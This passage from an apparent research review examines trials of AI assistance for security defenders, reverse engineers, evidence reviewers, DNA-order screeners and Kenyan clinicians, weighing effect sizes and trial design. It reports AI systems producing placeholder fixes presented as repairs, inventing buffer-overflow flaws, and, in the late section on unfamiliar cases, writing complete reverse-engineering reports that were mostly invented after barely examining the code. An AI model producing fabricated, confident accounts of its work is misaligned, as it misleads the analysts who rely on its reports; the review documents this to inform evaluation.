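The security results differ by one patch. Even if all 32 attempts were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 28 percentage points worse with AI to 41 points better. The AI group produced no fake fixes, contrary to the researchers' prediction, but two cases are too few to draw a conclusion.

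The average times are also hard to interpret, because more of the AI-assisted attempts ran out of time. If the averages count each timed-out attempt as 20 minutes, participants who finished took about 9 minutes with AI and 13.6 without. The chatbot may have helped people solve some problems quickly while leaving them stuck on others, or the difference may be due to chance.

The pilot showed why hidden tests are useful. Participants said they knew little about the databases and flaws involved, so they trusted the chatbot's answers with little checking. Asking them whether the patch worked would therefore not have revealed much. Some also noticed that changing one line could make the visible tests pass.

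For the main study, Biolo and colleagues plan to recruit 60 freelance developers, which they calculate is enough to detect a medium-sized effect. Participants will have 30 minutes per program and a choice of GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini or Claude Haiku 4.5. Participants can use these models for free, so the results will be a poor guide to what the strongest systems can do.

*Closing the Gap* (Steenhoek and colleagues, 2025) studied repair in more realistic conditions. As Biolo and colleagues describe it, 17 professional developers used an AI tool in their code editor to find and fix flaws in production code. The tool combined GPT-4 with CodeBERT, an older model. Only 18% of its alerts and 25% of its fixes were useful without significant problems, and many fixes contained placeholder code instead of working repairs. The study was observational, so it can't show whether the developers would have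 fixed more or fewer flaws without the tool.

### Understanding a program without its source

The best evidence on reverse engineering comes from *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested 24 self-described experts, who averaged six years' experience, and 24 self-described novices, who averaged two. They recruited mainly through personal and professional contacts and looked for people who had already used language models for reverse engineering. The novices were therefore beginners in reverse engineering, but not in computing or AI.

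Each participant analysed two programs, one of which was randomly assigned to be analysed with AI help. The researchers had built the programs to be similar in size and difficulty, with 26 functions and fewer than 500 lines each. Participants could read the decompiled code but not run it. For the AI-assisted program, they could ask a language model to summarise a function, suggest names, identify a standard algorithm, look for vulnerabilities or answer questions in a chat. The default model was GPT-4o, but they could switch to GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini Pro.

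Participants had to explain how an intruder could read a protected file. One of the programs, Secrets, stores encrypted files for several users. A flaw in its command for displaying files lets a user reach outside their folder and read a hash of the administrator's encryption key. The hash is a value calculated from the key, and an attacker can use it to check guesses. The key depends on only two bytes, so there are 65,536 possibilities. An attacker can try keys until one matches the hash, then use that key to decrypt the file.

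For each program, participants could earn seven points for recognising specific facts, such as the weakness of the key or the name of an encryption algorithm, and an eighth for a fully correct solution. Two researchers scored every explanation separately and agreed on 98% of the points.

Basque and colleagues divided each score by the minutes spent to get an understanding rate. Novices averaged 0.04 points per minute without AI and 0.07 with it, an increase of about 98% before rounding (p = 0.03). Experts' average rose only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant.

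The paper reports an effect size (Cliff's delta) of 0.38 for the novices, which means a randomly chosen AI-assisted result would beat a randomly chosen unaided one about 69% of the time. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but the effect size and p-value together imply a 95% interval for that figure from just over 50% to about 86%. AI probably helped the novices, but the true gain could be much smaller than a doubling.

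Like catches per minute in the phishing trial, the understanding rate combines speed and quality, so the 98% figure doesn't show how much more the novices understood or how much sooner they finished. High rates didn't come merely from giving up early, though. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up using the same data, reports that the ten people with the highest rates on the other program, RPC, averaged 6.7 of its seven factual points, while the ten with the lowest averaged 1.7.

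Basque and colleagues found no significant difference between AI-assisted novices, who scored 0.07 points per minute, and experts, who scored about 0.08, and concluded that AI brought novices to the level of experts. But the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a real difference. AI also seems to have helped some novices more than others. The ten people who did best with AI were five novices and five experts, while the ten who did worst were nine novices and one expert.

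### How often the AI misled people

The paper reports that 20 of the 96 explanations contained at least one misunderstanding, and ten of those 20 came from people working without AI. It does not support the claim, in a blog post by EURECOM, the French research institute where one of the researchers works, that AI suggestions led participants to pursue false hypotheses in about 20% of sessions.

In only three of 48 AI-assisted sessions, or about 6%, did the participant's explanation include a flaw that the AI had invented. Each was a buffer overflow, a bug that lets a program write data past the end of the memory set aside for it. These participants spent more than three times as long as average on the functions concerned. Others may have followed a false lead and abandoned it before writing their explanation, so the AI may have misled people in more than 6% of sessions. But there is no sign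 that AI made misunderstandings more common overall.

Of the AI's features, vulnerability finding had the worst results. Participants who used it more tended to score lower on understanding (a correlation of −0.35, p = 0.01). Basque and colleagues treat this as evidence that the feature was harmful, but participants chose when to use it, and those who were already lost may have been more likely to try it. Participants used it in only 34 of their 1,517 interactions with the AI, so a few people could also account for much of the correlation. Some comments do support the researchers' view, as several participants found the feature unreliable and one novice decided it would have been better to search for the flaw without it.

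Participants got more from asking what a piece of code did. Those who asked for a summary and then renamed the function themselves tended to have higher understanding rates. Participants who created more names, comments and other labels by hand also understood more, but those with more AI-created labels did not. This may be because choosing a name forces the analyst to decide what the code does. These are also correlations, though, and people who understand a program well find it easier to name its parts.

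### Why novices gained more

One explanation is that the AI mostly supplied knowledge the experts already had. Both programs contained standard algorithms, such as Base64, which encodes data as text. An experienced reverse engineer may recognise one at a glance, while a novice may have to work through it line by line. One novice reported being "kinda mind blown" when the AI identified two of these algorithms almost instantly.

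The AI's accuracy fits this explanation. For functions containing well-known algorithms, it chose a suitable name 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people. For other functions, it did so 57% of the time and people 65%, a difference that could be due to chance. (The paper calls the first difference statistically significant but prints its p-value as 0.4, possibly a misprint for 0.04.) Recognizing standard algorithms also raised scores, since five of the 14 factual points across the two programs were for naming them.

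AI also helped experts with standard algorithms, but it did not clearly raise their points per minute. With AI, they spent much less time on four functions that implemented such algorithms and more than four times as long on two functions written specially for the programs. Basque and colleagues suggest that experts moved their effort from routine code to unusual code. If so, they may have studied the difficult parts more thoroughly.

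A ceiling on the scores can't explain much of the difference. Experts averaged 5.4 of 8 points on RPC and 4.2 on Secrets across both conditions, so most could have scored considerably higher.

The size of the difference between novices and experts is also uncertain. The gain from AI was significant for novices and not for experts, but this does not show that the gains differ, and the paper reports no direct test. Even if experts had done exactly as well with AI as without it, a test of whether novices gained more would have produced a p-value of roughly 0.12, based on the group sizes and the novices' effect size. Novices also gained more than professionals in the Copilot trials, which makes a real difference more likely, though neither study shows whether it holds for attackers.

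In the code review experiment, experienced developers gained nothing measurable from GPT-4's reviews, but with a perfect review they went from finding half the planted flaws to finding nearly all of them. Their experience did not stop them from benefiting from a better review, so the limit was what GPT-4 could find.

If this is right, the advantage for novices depends on the model and may not last. Doria and colleagues found that three newer systems working alone, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, performed about as well on the two programs as the best ten people in the original study. Systems like these may help experts much more than GPT-4o did. But the perfect reviews contained no false alarms, so developers could safely accept every comment. Real systems make mistakes, and experts would gain only if they could recognise those mistakes in less time than the system saved them.

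## What has been tested with public-health and biosecurity staff?

Researchers have tested AI far less with public-health and biosecurity staff than with security analysts. The randomized trial closest to their daily work had five participants and could not establish whether AI saved them time. The largest studies of health workers come from clinics in Kenya, where an AI safety check improved what clinicians wrote down about diagnosis and treatment but did not clearly improve patient outcomes.

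### Five tasks and their right answers

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) uses "biosecurity" mainly to mean preventing people from deliberately making, acquiring or releasing harmful biological agents. "Biosafety" concerns accidents in legitimate research. The paper's discussion of AI uplift shows that the research is lopsided, since every controlled study of people it covers measures help with skills an attacker would need.

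A trial with defenders could measure at least five tasks.

| Task | Correct answer | Who can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting outbreak signals in news and clinic reports | An early warning of a real outbreak, with few false alarms | Epidemiologists, once tests and case counts are in |
| Investigating an outbreak | The right case definition, source and route of spread | A laboratory, if samples survive, or the designer of a simulated outbreak |
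| Reviewing evidence for a decision | Relevant studies, accurately reported, and a conclusion that follows from them | Independent reviewers who read the same papers |
| Screening DNA orders and customers | Dangerous sequences recognised, and each customer's identity and purpose verified | Experts for the sequence, but perhaps nobody for the customer's intentions |
| Reviewing experiments for biosafety | The real hazards found and suitable precautions set | A panel of biosafety specialists, who may disagree |

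None of the studies below covers outbreak investigation or biosafety review. Researchers could test outbreak investigation with a simulated outbreak whose source they had chosen. They could test biosafety review by planting hazards in experimental plans, as Tufano and colleagues planted flaws in programs.

### Spotting outbreaks

Epidemic-intelligence analysts search news and health data for early signs of an outbreak. No published trial appears to have compared their work with and without AI. *AI Agents and Epidemic Intelligence on Respiratory Infectious Diseases* proposes agents that would collect signals, assess the risk and recommend a response under human oversight, but it is a conceptual framework and includes no tests.

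Other claims are about the software rather than the people who use it. *From fragmented to integrated surveillance in LMICs* reports that BlueDot, a system that combines more than 100 data sources with airline data, warned of COVID-19 nine days before the World Health Organization's official alerts. One success picked out afterwards doesn't show how many false alarms the system raised, or whether analysts reading the same sources would have noticed the outbreak just as early. The paper also acknowledges that AI systems produce many alerts that people must check.

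A trial could give analysts reports from past outbreaks and measure how soon they raised the alarm. Analysts may remember how a famous outbreak ended, and the AI's training data may cover it, so researchers would need to use obscure outbreaks or ones more recent than the training data.

### Reviewing evidence in a hurry

During an outbreak, officials need summaries of new research within days. *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* (Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized crossover trial of AI summaries, run in 2025 at Japan's national reference centre for emerging infectious diseases. Four doctors and a pharmacist, all experienced reviewers, each read four papers on mpox. They had a summary by OpenAI's o3 model for some papers and only the paper itself for others. For each paper, they filled in a form with a summary, an assessment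 and a proposed clinical action.

The task took 27.5 minutes on average with o3's summary and 34.5 without. After adjusting for differences between reviewers and papers, Ishikane and colleagues estimate that reviewers were 7.9 minutes faster with the summary, with a 95% interval from 1.5 minutes slower to 17.3 minutes faster. They had planned the trial to detect a saving of ten minutes.

A specialist who did not know which forms had involved AI marked all 20 summaries as accurate. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because only nine of the summaries involved AI, and nine correct out of nine is compatible with a true error rate of up to about a third. The researchers gave o3 only the first 10,000 characters of each paper, probably half or less of a typical one. Because o3 summarised English papers in Japanese for Japanese readers, some of the time saved may have come from translation, although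 the control condition allowed translation software.

A different problem is that competent reviewers can produce quite different reviews, as a British comparison illustrates. *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise run with two government departments in early 2024. Two junior researchers separately reviewed how new technology affects British growth and productivity. One worked without AI, and the other used GPT-4, Claude 2 and two AI search tools, Elicit and Consensus.

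The AI-assisted review took 90.5 hours and the other 117.75, a saving of 23%. The assisted researcher was 36 hours ahead before revisions, but then spent nearly nine hours more on revisions than the other researcher because the government readers judged the other first draft stronger. The final reviews were of similar quality, but only four of the 38 studies cited appeared in both. Because each condition had only one person, it is impossible to tell how much of any difference came from the AI rather than the researcher, and Egan and colleagues call the exercise effectively a case study.

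Later work on evidence reviews has not filled the gap. Avis (2026) describes how AI tools were used in 19 research products for development and diplomacy, and finds the tools promising in the early stages but of limited use on complex questions. In *How can AI support responsive and rapid research scoping and evidence synthesis* (2025), which is closer to public health, the British research unit NIHR HAPRU used Elicit to repeat a 2025 review on promoting physical activity among disadvantaged older people. This comparison can show whether Elicit reaches similar findings, but not whether it makes a reviewer better.

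*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) tested a more recent model, GPT-5.4, on choosing which studies to include. In its fastest run, the model screened the studies in about 46 minutes. The researchers warn against comparing this directly with the reviewers' hours, because it is computer processing time rather than human labour.

### Checking who orders DNA

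Screening DNA orders is the biosecurity task that most resembles alert triage. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* describes a process in which companies verify a customer's identity and basic legitimacy when the customer opens an account, then check shipping and payment details for each order. If the ordered sequence matches a dangerous one, staff also investigate who will use the DNA and for what.

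*Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* finds that recent national and industry standards largely agree on customer screening checks. Agreeing on which sequences should trigger them is harder. *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* describes a prototype test set built by an industry working group, which found accuracy difficult to assess, partly because definitions of risk are ambiguous.

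AI could make gene synthesis screening cheaper. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security*, which discusses the American screening framework, reports that many commenters considered manual review of false alarms the greatest cost of screening, because it requires expert staff.

The most direct test is *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, which compared AI models with human screeners. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with access to bibliographic and sanctions databases, had a pass rate of 90%, against about 80% for the human screeners. The cost per customer fell from $14.04 to $1.18, which includes the cost of the time a person would spend reviewing the AI's report.

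These pass rates measure how well the AI gathered information, not whether a screener who reads its report makes better decisions. The cost estimate also allows only about one minute of human review. Gathering information with AI cost an average of $0.23, which leaves 95 cents for review at the study's wage of $54 an hour. At the same wage, the $14.04 estimate for manual work pays for about 16 minutes. Bono's analysts spent nearly two minutes on each email the agent had cleared, and 46% of the analysts still missed the planted attack.

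A screener can check an order carefully and still make the wrong decision. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes that a malicious customer may work at a legitimate institution or pose as a qualified researcher. A trial can therefore assess whether a screener followed the evidence, but in a real case, following the evidence may not reveal whether the order was safe.

### An AI safety check in Nairobi

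Much larger studies exist in ordinary medicine. Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Its tool, AI Consult, reads a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red warning but can then ignore it.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied a version of the tool based on GPT-4o from January to April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. The paper gives the total as 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

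From March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). They made one fewer diagnostic error per 18 visits and one fewer treatment error per 14. These figures imply that the doctors found diagnostic errors in about a third of the control group's visits and treatment errors in more than half.

When two of the doctors rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only fair, with a kappa between 0.22 and 0.29 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Random disagreement between raters who don't know which group they are judging usually hides a difference rather than creating one. A more serious concern is that the doctors judged written notes. If the tool reminds a clinician to record a symptom, the clinician looks more careful on paper even if the patient's care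 is the same. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the control group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

The benefit also depended on how Penda introduced the tool. In the first month, clinicians ignored many red warnings, and the estimated fall in treatment errors was only 4%, with a confidence interval that included zero. Penda then made the software faster, coached the clinicians and told each one how they ranked against colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning dropped to 20% in the AI group but stayed at 40% in the control group. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and helped analyse it.

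A second trial, funded by the Gates Foundation, followed patients more closely. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, which again ran on GPT-4o, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

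Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The estimate may have changed direction because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's. The trial did not show that AI reduced treatment failure, though a modest benefit remains possible.

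Experts again rated the AI group's notes higher for both diagnosis and treatment. The University of Birmingham's headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, is based on this kind of secondary result.

Agweyu and colleagues also asked the experts to review 1,000 of the AI's red warnings. They considered 92% of the warnings safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but clinicians fully followed the advice in only about 20% of cases. The experts judged that 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. Many of these clinicians seem to have trusted good warnings too little, unlike Bono's analysts, who trusted a reassuring verdict too much.

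### Why rare harms need enormous trials

The Penda studies show that trials need many more patients when the outcome is rare. Errors in the notes were so common that a few thousand rated visits were enough. Agweyu and colleagues aimed for 9,000 patients, which they calculated was enough to detect a drop in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, but not a much smaller drop. Only 31 patients died or went to hospital, and simulations suggested that detecting a modest change in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

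Malicious DNA customers are presumably much rarer still. Suppose that screeners working alone catch 70% of them and that AI raises this to 85%. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 0.05 threshold, the number of malicious customers that each group must assess is roughly

7.85 × [0.70 × 0.30 + 0.85 × 0.15] / (0.85 − 0.70)² ≈ 118

If malicious customers make up a share s of the queue, each group must assess about 118 / s customers in total.

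| Malicious share of customers | Customers per group | Hours of manual screening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 236 | 61 |
| 1 in 10 | 1,180 | 310 |
| 1 in 100 | 11,800 | 3,100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 118,000 | 31,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,180,000 | 310,000 |

(The hours assume 15.6 minutes per customer, the time implied by the manual cost and wage above.)

At one in 1,000, the control group's work would take one person about 17 years. These figures are optimistic because they treat every decision as independent. The trial needs more cases if the same screener makes hundreds of decisions. There are also few people to recruit. The think tank IFP counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis, less than half the number of participants in the median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed.

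Researchers can make the trial much smaller by inventing malicious customers and adding them to the queue. But a screener who finds a malicious customer in every second file will be more alert than one who may never find any. The invented customers must also resemble real attackers, and there are few known cases to copy.

Even with larger samples, researchers can't calculate recall in a live queue unless they know which of the approved customers were malicious. If an attacker never uses the DNA, or nobody traces it back to the order, the company's records will show a correct approval. Outbreak warnings are also hard to check, because confirmation may take weeks and a small outbreak may end before anyone identifies it. Microsoft, by contrast, could take 93 reported emails from its own staff and have experts label every one.

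### How far clinical trials can stand in

Biosecurity trials are hard to run, and clinical trials are only a partial substitute. Clinicians and outbreak investigators both have to interpret incomplete reports and decide what to do before they can be certain. One lesson from the Penda studies about introducing AI is that good warnings achieve little if staff ignore them. Another is that better paperwork may not lead to better outcomes.

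Their methods would also work in biosecurity. In the first study, AI Consult ran silently for the control group, so the researchers could see which warnings those clinicians would have received. A DNA company could likewise run an AI silently during customer checks to find out where it and the staff disagreed. This would not reveal the malicious customers that both had missed.

The size of the benefit does not transfer to specialists who check DNA customers. It came from GPT-4o helping Penda's clinicians, who made frequent errors across a wide range of illnesses. The University of Birmingham's announcement says that researchers still need to evaluate whether the findings apply in richer countries, where standards of care are already high. The specialists differ from Penda's clinicians even more than doctors in those countries do.

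The clinical evidence is most relevant to outbreaks, because 60% of the patients in the second trial had a fever or an infection. Fuller notes might help an epidemiologist connect these cases, but the trial's main outcome concerned individual patients, not whether anyone noticed a cluster.

The clinical evidence is least relevant to deliberate attacks. Patients usually want the clinician to find out what is wrong, whereas a malicious customer wants to mislead the screener and may learn what the AI checks for. Avoiding one treatment error in every 14 visits would be valuable in a clinic even if the tool didn't help with the rarest diseases. But in DNA screening, one wrong approval could matter more than thousands of correct ones, so an AI that reduced the average error rate but was easier to fool with forged credentials could leave the public less safe.

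## When does the AI alone do better than the expert using it?

An AI working alone tends to do better than an expert using it when the AI is more accurate than the expert and the expert makes the final decision on every case. Experts contribute more when they can see where the AI has failed. Most defender trials can't distinguish these situations because they compare people with and without AI but never test the AI by itself.

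### The missing third score

Let H be the score of people working alone, A the score of the AI working alone and C the score of people using the AI. A trial with two groups measures H and C and reports the difference, C − H, as uplift. C − A is positive if people improve the AI's work and negative if they make it worse. To measure it, researchers need an AI-alone arm, in which the AI does the same task on the same cases.

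*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that tested people alone, the AI alone, and people using the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, but the AI alone scored 73%. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, while the AI alone again scored 73%.

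The people judging hotel reviews would have done better by accepting every AI verdict. In the bird task, people and AI together did better than either alone. Without the AI-alone arm, the researchers would have reported only an uplift of 14 points for reviews and nine for birds, and the AI would have seemed more useful for the reviews.

### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and her co-authors pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that scored people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but 0.23 below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39 below).

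The effect of combining a person and an AI depended largely on which did better alone. Adding a person lowered the score by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better, and adding the AI raised it by 0.46 when the person was better.

The type of task also mattered. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, the human and AI together scored 0.27 below whichever of the two did better alone, but in creation tasks, where people made something open-ended such as a text or an image, they scored 0.19 above it. Only 34 effect sizes came from creation tasks, so that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Alert triage is a decision task, while writing an incident summary or a patch is a creation task.

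Some arithmetic helps to explain why a good AI is hard to improve on. Suppose a person sees all of the AI's answers and makes the final decision. The AI is right in a share A of cases. The person spoils a share s of its right answers and fixes a share f of its wrong ones. The combined score is then

C = A × (1 − s) + (1 − A) × f

which is higher than A only if f / s is greater than A / (1 − A). If the AI is right half the time, the person only has to fix wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoil right ones. If it is right 73% of the time, as with the hotel reviews, the person must fix wrong answers at 2.7 times the rate. At 90% the ratio is nine, and at 99% it is 99.

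Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average.

The overall loss of 0.23 is probably slightly too pessimistic. The combination is compared with the higher of two measured scores, the person's or the AI's, and chance is more likely to have raised the higher one. This bias can't explain the gains in studies where people were better than the AI, because it makes gains look smaller. The results also varied greatly between experiments. In the code review experiment by Tufano and colleagues, for example, developers were slightly better than GPT-4 at finding the planted flaws, but starting from its reviews did not help them find more.

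The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so the AI systems in them are much older than current language models. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a narrative review, still describes the same split between decision and creation tasks. The arithmetic above doesn't depend on the type of AI, but the values of f and s might. If a language model can answer questions about its reasoning, its answers may make its errors easier to find or more convincing.

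### The phishing agent without its analysts

Bono did not include an AI-alone arm in his phishing trial, but he reported the agent's precision and recall when describing his method, so the agent's performance alone can be compared with the trial results.

| | Analyst alone | Agent alone | Analyst checking the agent's flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original 93 emails** | | | |
| Precision | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
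| Recall | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| F1 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| **Agent with 80% precision and recall** | | | |
| Precision | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Recall | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| F1 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

On the original emails, the agent alone would have done better than the analysts using it. Bono's 77% improvement in F1 compares analysts using the agent (last column) with unaided analysts (first column). The agent alone would have improved on the unaided analysts by about 89%.

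Analysts do worse than the agent alone because the workflow shows them only the emails that the agent has flagged. They can reject a flag but can't recover an attack that the agent missed. When every flag is right, any rejection is a mistake, and analysts rejected 12% of the correct flags.

A less accurate agent leaves analysts more errors to correct. Among 25 emails, the agent with 80% precision and recall makes four correct flags and one wrong one. Analysts rejected an average of 0.48 correct flags and 0.46 wrong ones, so they discarded about one real attack for every false alarm they removed. This raised precision but lowered recall. F1 was 0.77 with the analysts' check and 0.80 without it, a difference too small to mean much. But the trial's pay scheme weighted real attacks four times as heavily as false alarms, and by that weighting the check did more harm than good. If analysts kept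 rejecting correct and wrong flags at the same rates, checking would help only if more than half of the agent's flags were wrong.

Having the analysts read every email would not have made them better than the agent alone. On the full queue of 25 emails, the agent alone would have caught four of the five attacks and raised one false alarm. Analysts who saw its verdicts and read every email caught about as many attacks but raised about three false alarms. Counting every verdict equally, unaided analysts were right 68% of the time, analysts with the agent 83% and the agent alone 92%. The analysts corrected half of the agent's wrong verdicts and overturned 14% of its right ones, so the first rate was 3.7 times the second. To improve on an agent that is right 92% of the time, it would have had to be more than 11.5 times the second.

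These figures don't make a strong case for removing the analysts. The agent caught all 11 malicious emails, but that result is consistent with a true recall as low as about 72%. Bono set the agent's 80% score by planting errors in the queue, and real errors may be easier or harder to notice than those. The comparison does show that the trial's large uplift isn't evidence that the analysts improved on the agent's verdicts.

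### Doctors who scored lower than their chatbot

The best-known trial that also tested the AI alone comes from medicine. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. All could use their normal reference sources, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from awarded points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

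Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of two points (95% interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial ran in November and December 2023, so the model is nearly three years old, but the result is striking because physicians gained almost nothing from an AI that could do much better than they did.

Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may not have known how to prompt the model. The researchers had refined their prompt before the test, while the physicians had to write theirs during it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review, points out that the trial did not test this or any other explanation. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a follow-up trial that started from the premise of poor prompting and gave clinicians a custom version of GPT-4 with instructions to support collaboration. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management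 Reasoning*, a companion trial with 92 physicians, those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it on open-ended questions about how to manage a patient's care, so the lack of a clear benefit in diagnosis may not extend to other medical tasks.

The score of 92% also overstates what GPT-4 did unaided. Clinicians had already examined the patients, chosen the relevant facts and summarised them. The scoring may have favoured the model too, because points were given for writing out the evidence on each side, which takes a hurried physician much longer than a chatbot. Goh and colleagues warn against using their result to justify diagnosis without a physician's oversight.

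People may also reject good advice for reasons unrelated to their skill. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 members of the public to judge whether written statements were true, with verdicts from a simulated AI that was 54% or 89% accurate. The participants' adjustments made the AI's verdicts worse or had no effect. They departed from the AI more when it was more confident, especially when it said someone was lying. Loconte and colleagues attribute this partly to overconfidence and partly to the social consequences of accusing someone. Staff who screen DNA customers face similar consequences when they turn down an apparently respectable scientist, though nobody seems to have tested whether this affects their decisions.

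### Newer models on the reverse-engineering tasks

Doria and colleagues (October 2026) had nine models work alone on the two programs that people had analysed in Basque and colleagues' study. Each model could use a standard decompiler and had five attempts per program. The researchers compared its average score on each program with that of the ten people who had earned the most points per minute on it.

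The study used a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data rule out a shortfall larger than a chosen margin, here one point out of seven. Three models passed the test on both programs.

| | RPC (of 7) | Secrets (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Other six models (range) | 0.0–3.6 | 2.0–3.4 |

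The three successful models took about 11 minutes per program. The top ten people averaged 75 minutes on RPC and 47 on Secrets.

It is unclear whether this compares the models with unaided people. Each participant in the original study had AI help with one of the two programs. Doria and colleagues say they ranked all 48 participants on each program, which would mix people who had help with people who did not, but elsewhere they call the top ten "unassisted". The human scores could therefore represent H or a mixture of H and C.

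The participants mainly had GPT-4o and other models from 2024, so any of the top ten who used AI were not using the same models that were tested alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model, scored only 2.2 and 3.2 when working alone, so GPT-4o would probably have scored well below the best people too. The results therefore show that some recent models can match skilled analysts who had older AI or none, but not whether an analyst using GPT-5.5 Pro would do better or worse than the model alone.

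The models may also have had an advantage over the people. Both programs and their source code were public before some of the models finished training, and Doria and colleagues can't rule out that the models had been trained on them. The scoring criteria and solutions were never public.

### Where people improved on the AI

The clearest recent evidence in favour of human help comes from a hacking contest. In a capture-the-flag contest, players solve security puzzles to find hidden text, the flag, which proves that they have succeeded. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the 17 new puzzles from a 24-hour university contest. The best was a proprietary agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models available to contestants in the study. It solved 12 puzzles and scored 4,900 points, which would have put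 it second among the human teams.

The agent's developers then helped it solve two of the five puzzles it had failed, which raised its score to 5,700 points, enough for first place. On one of the two, the agent had used up its budget trying to open a graphical program, which could not run because the test environment had no screen. A person told it to study the code instead, gave it a file that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested looking at more of the code.

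The gain is probably real but hard to measure. The helpers had built the agent and knew it unusually well. The agent had up to three attempts at each puzzle before it got help, but nobody gave it another attempt without help to see whether it would have succeeded anyway.

Ordinary contestants seem to have added much less. When the AI suggested commands or code, they typically ran them and pasted back the output within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of these suggestions. Tang and colleagues conclude that poor prompts and missing context often held contestants back more than the model's limits did.

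A contest shows immediately whether a flag is correct, so the developers knew which five puzzles needed attention and could leave the other 12 alone. They could not spoil a right answer, so s in the formula above was zero and every fix was a net gain. Bono's analysts had no such signal and had to second-guess right and wrong verdicts alike.

Some defensive work does provide a signal of whether an answer is right. An engineer can test a patch, and a researcher who suspects a flaw can try to exploit it. For triage, the best available signal may be the AI's own confidence. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to calculate how much human review an AI needs to reach a given reliability. They tested it with 16 agents on 750 audits of patient records. Working alone, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76%, GPT-5.4 needed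 human review of 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, presumably because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes.

Another option is to divide the work in advance and give the AI only the parts it does better. Vaccaro and colleagues found just three experiments that tried this. The combination did slightly better than the person or AI alone, but the estimate was far too imprecise to be useful.

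### Unfamiliar cases, hostile inputs and responsibility

An AI that does well on a test may fail on other kinds of cases, and it may sound just as confident when it does. In tests by Doria and colleagues, 17 of the models' attempts scored zero. In 12 of these, the model barely examined the program but still produced a complete report, most of it invented. A reader who checked only whether the report looked thorough could easily have accepted it.

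Real programs are also often much larger than the two in the experiment. The successful models looked at nearly all of the code and rarely went back to it, which works only if they can take in all of it at once. Doria and colleagues calculated that 39% of a sample of Windows applications would be too large even for models that can take in a million tokens (a token is a short piece of text or code).

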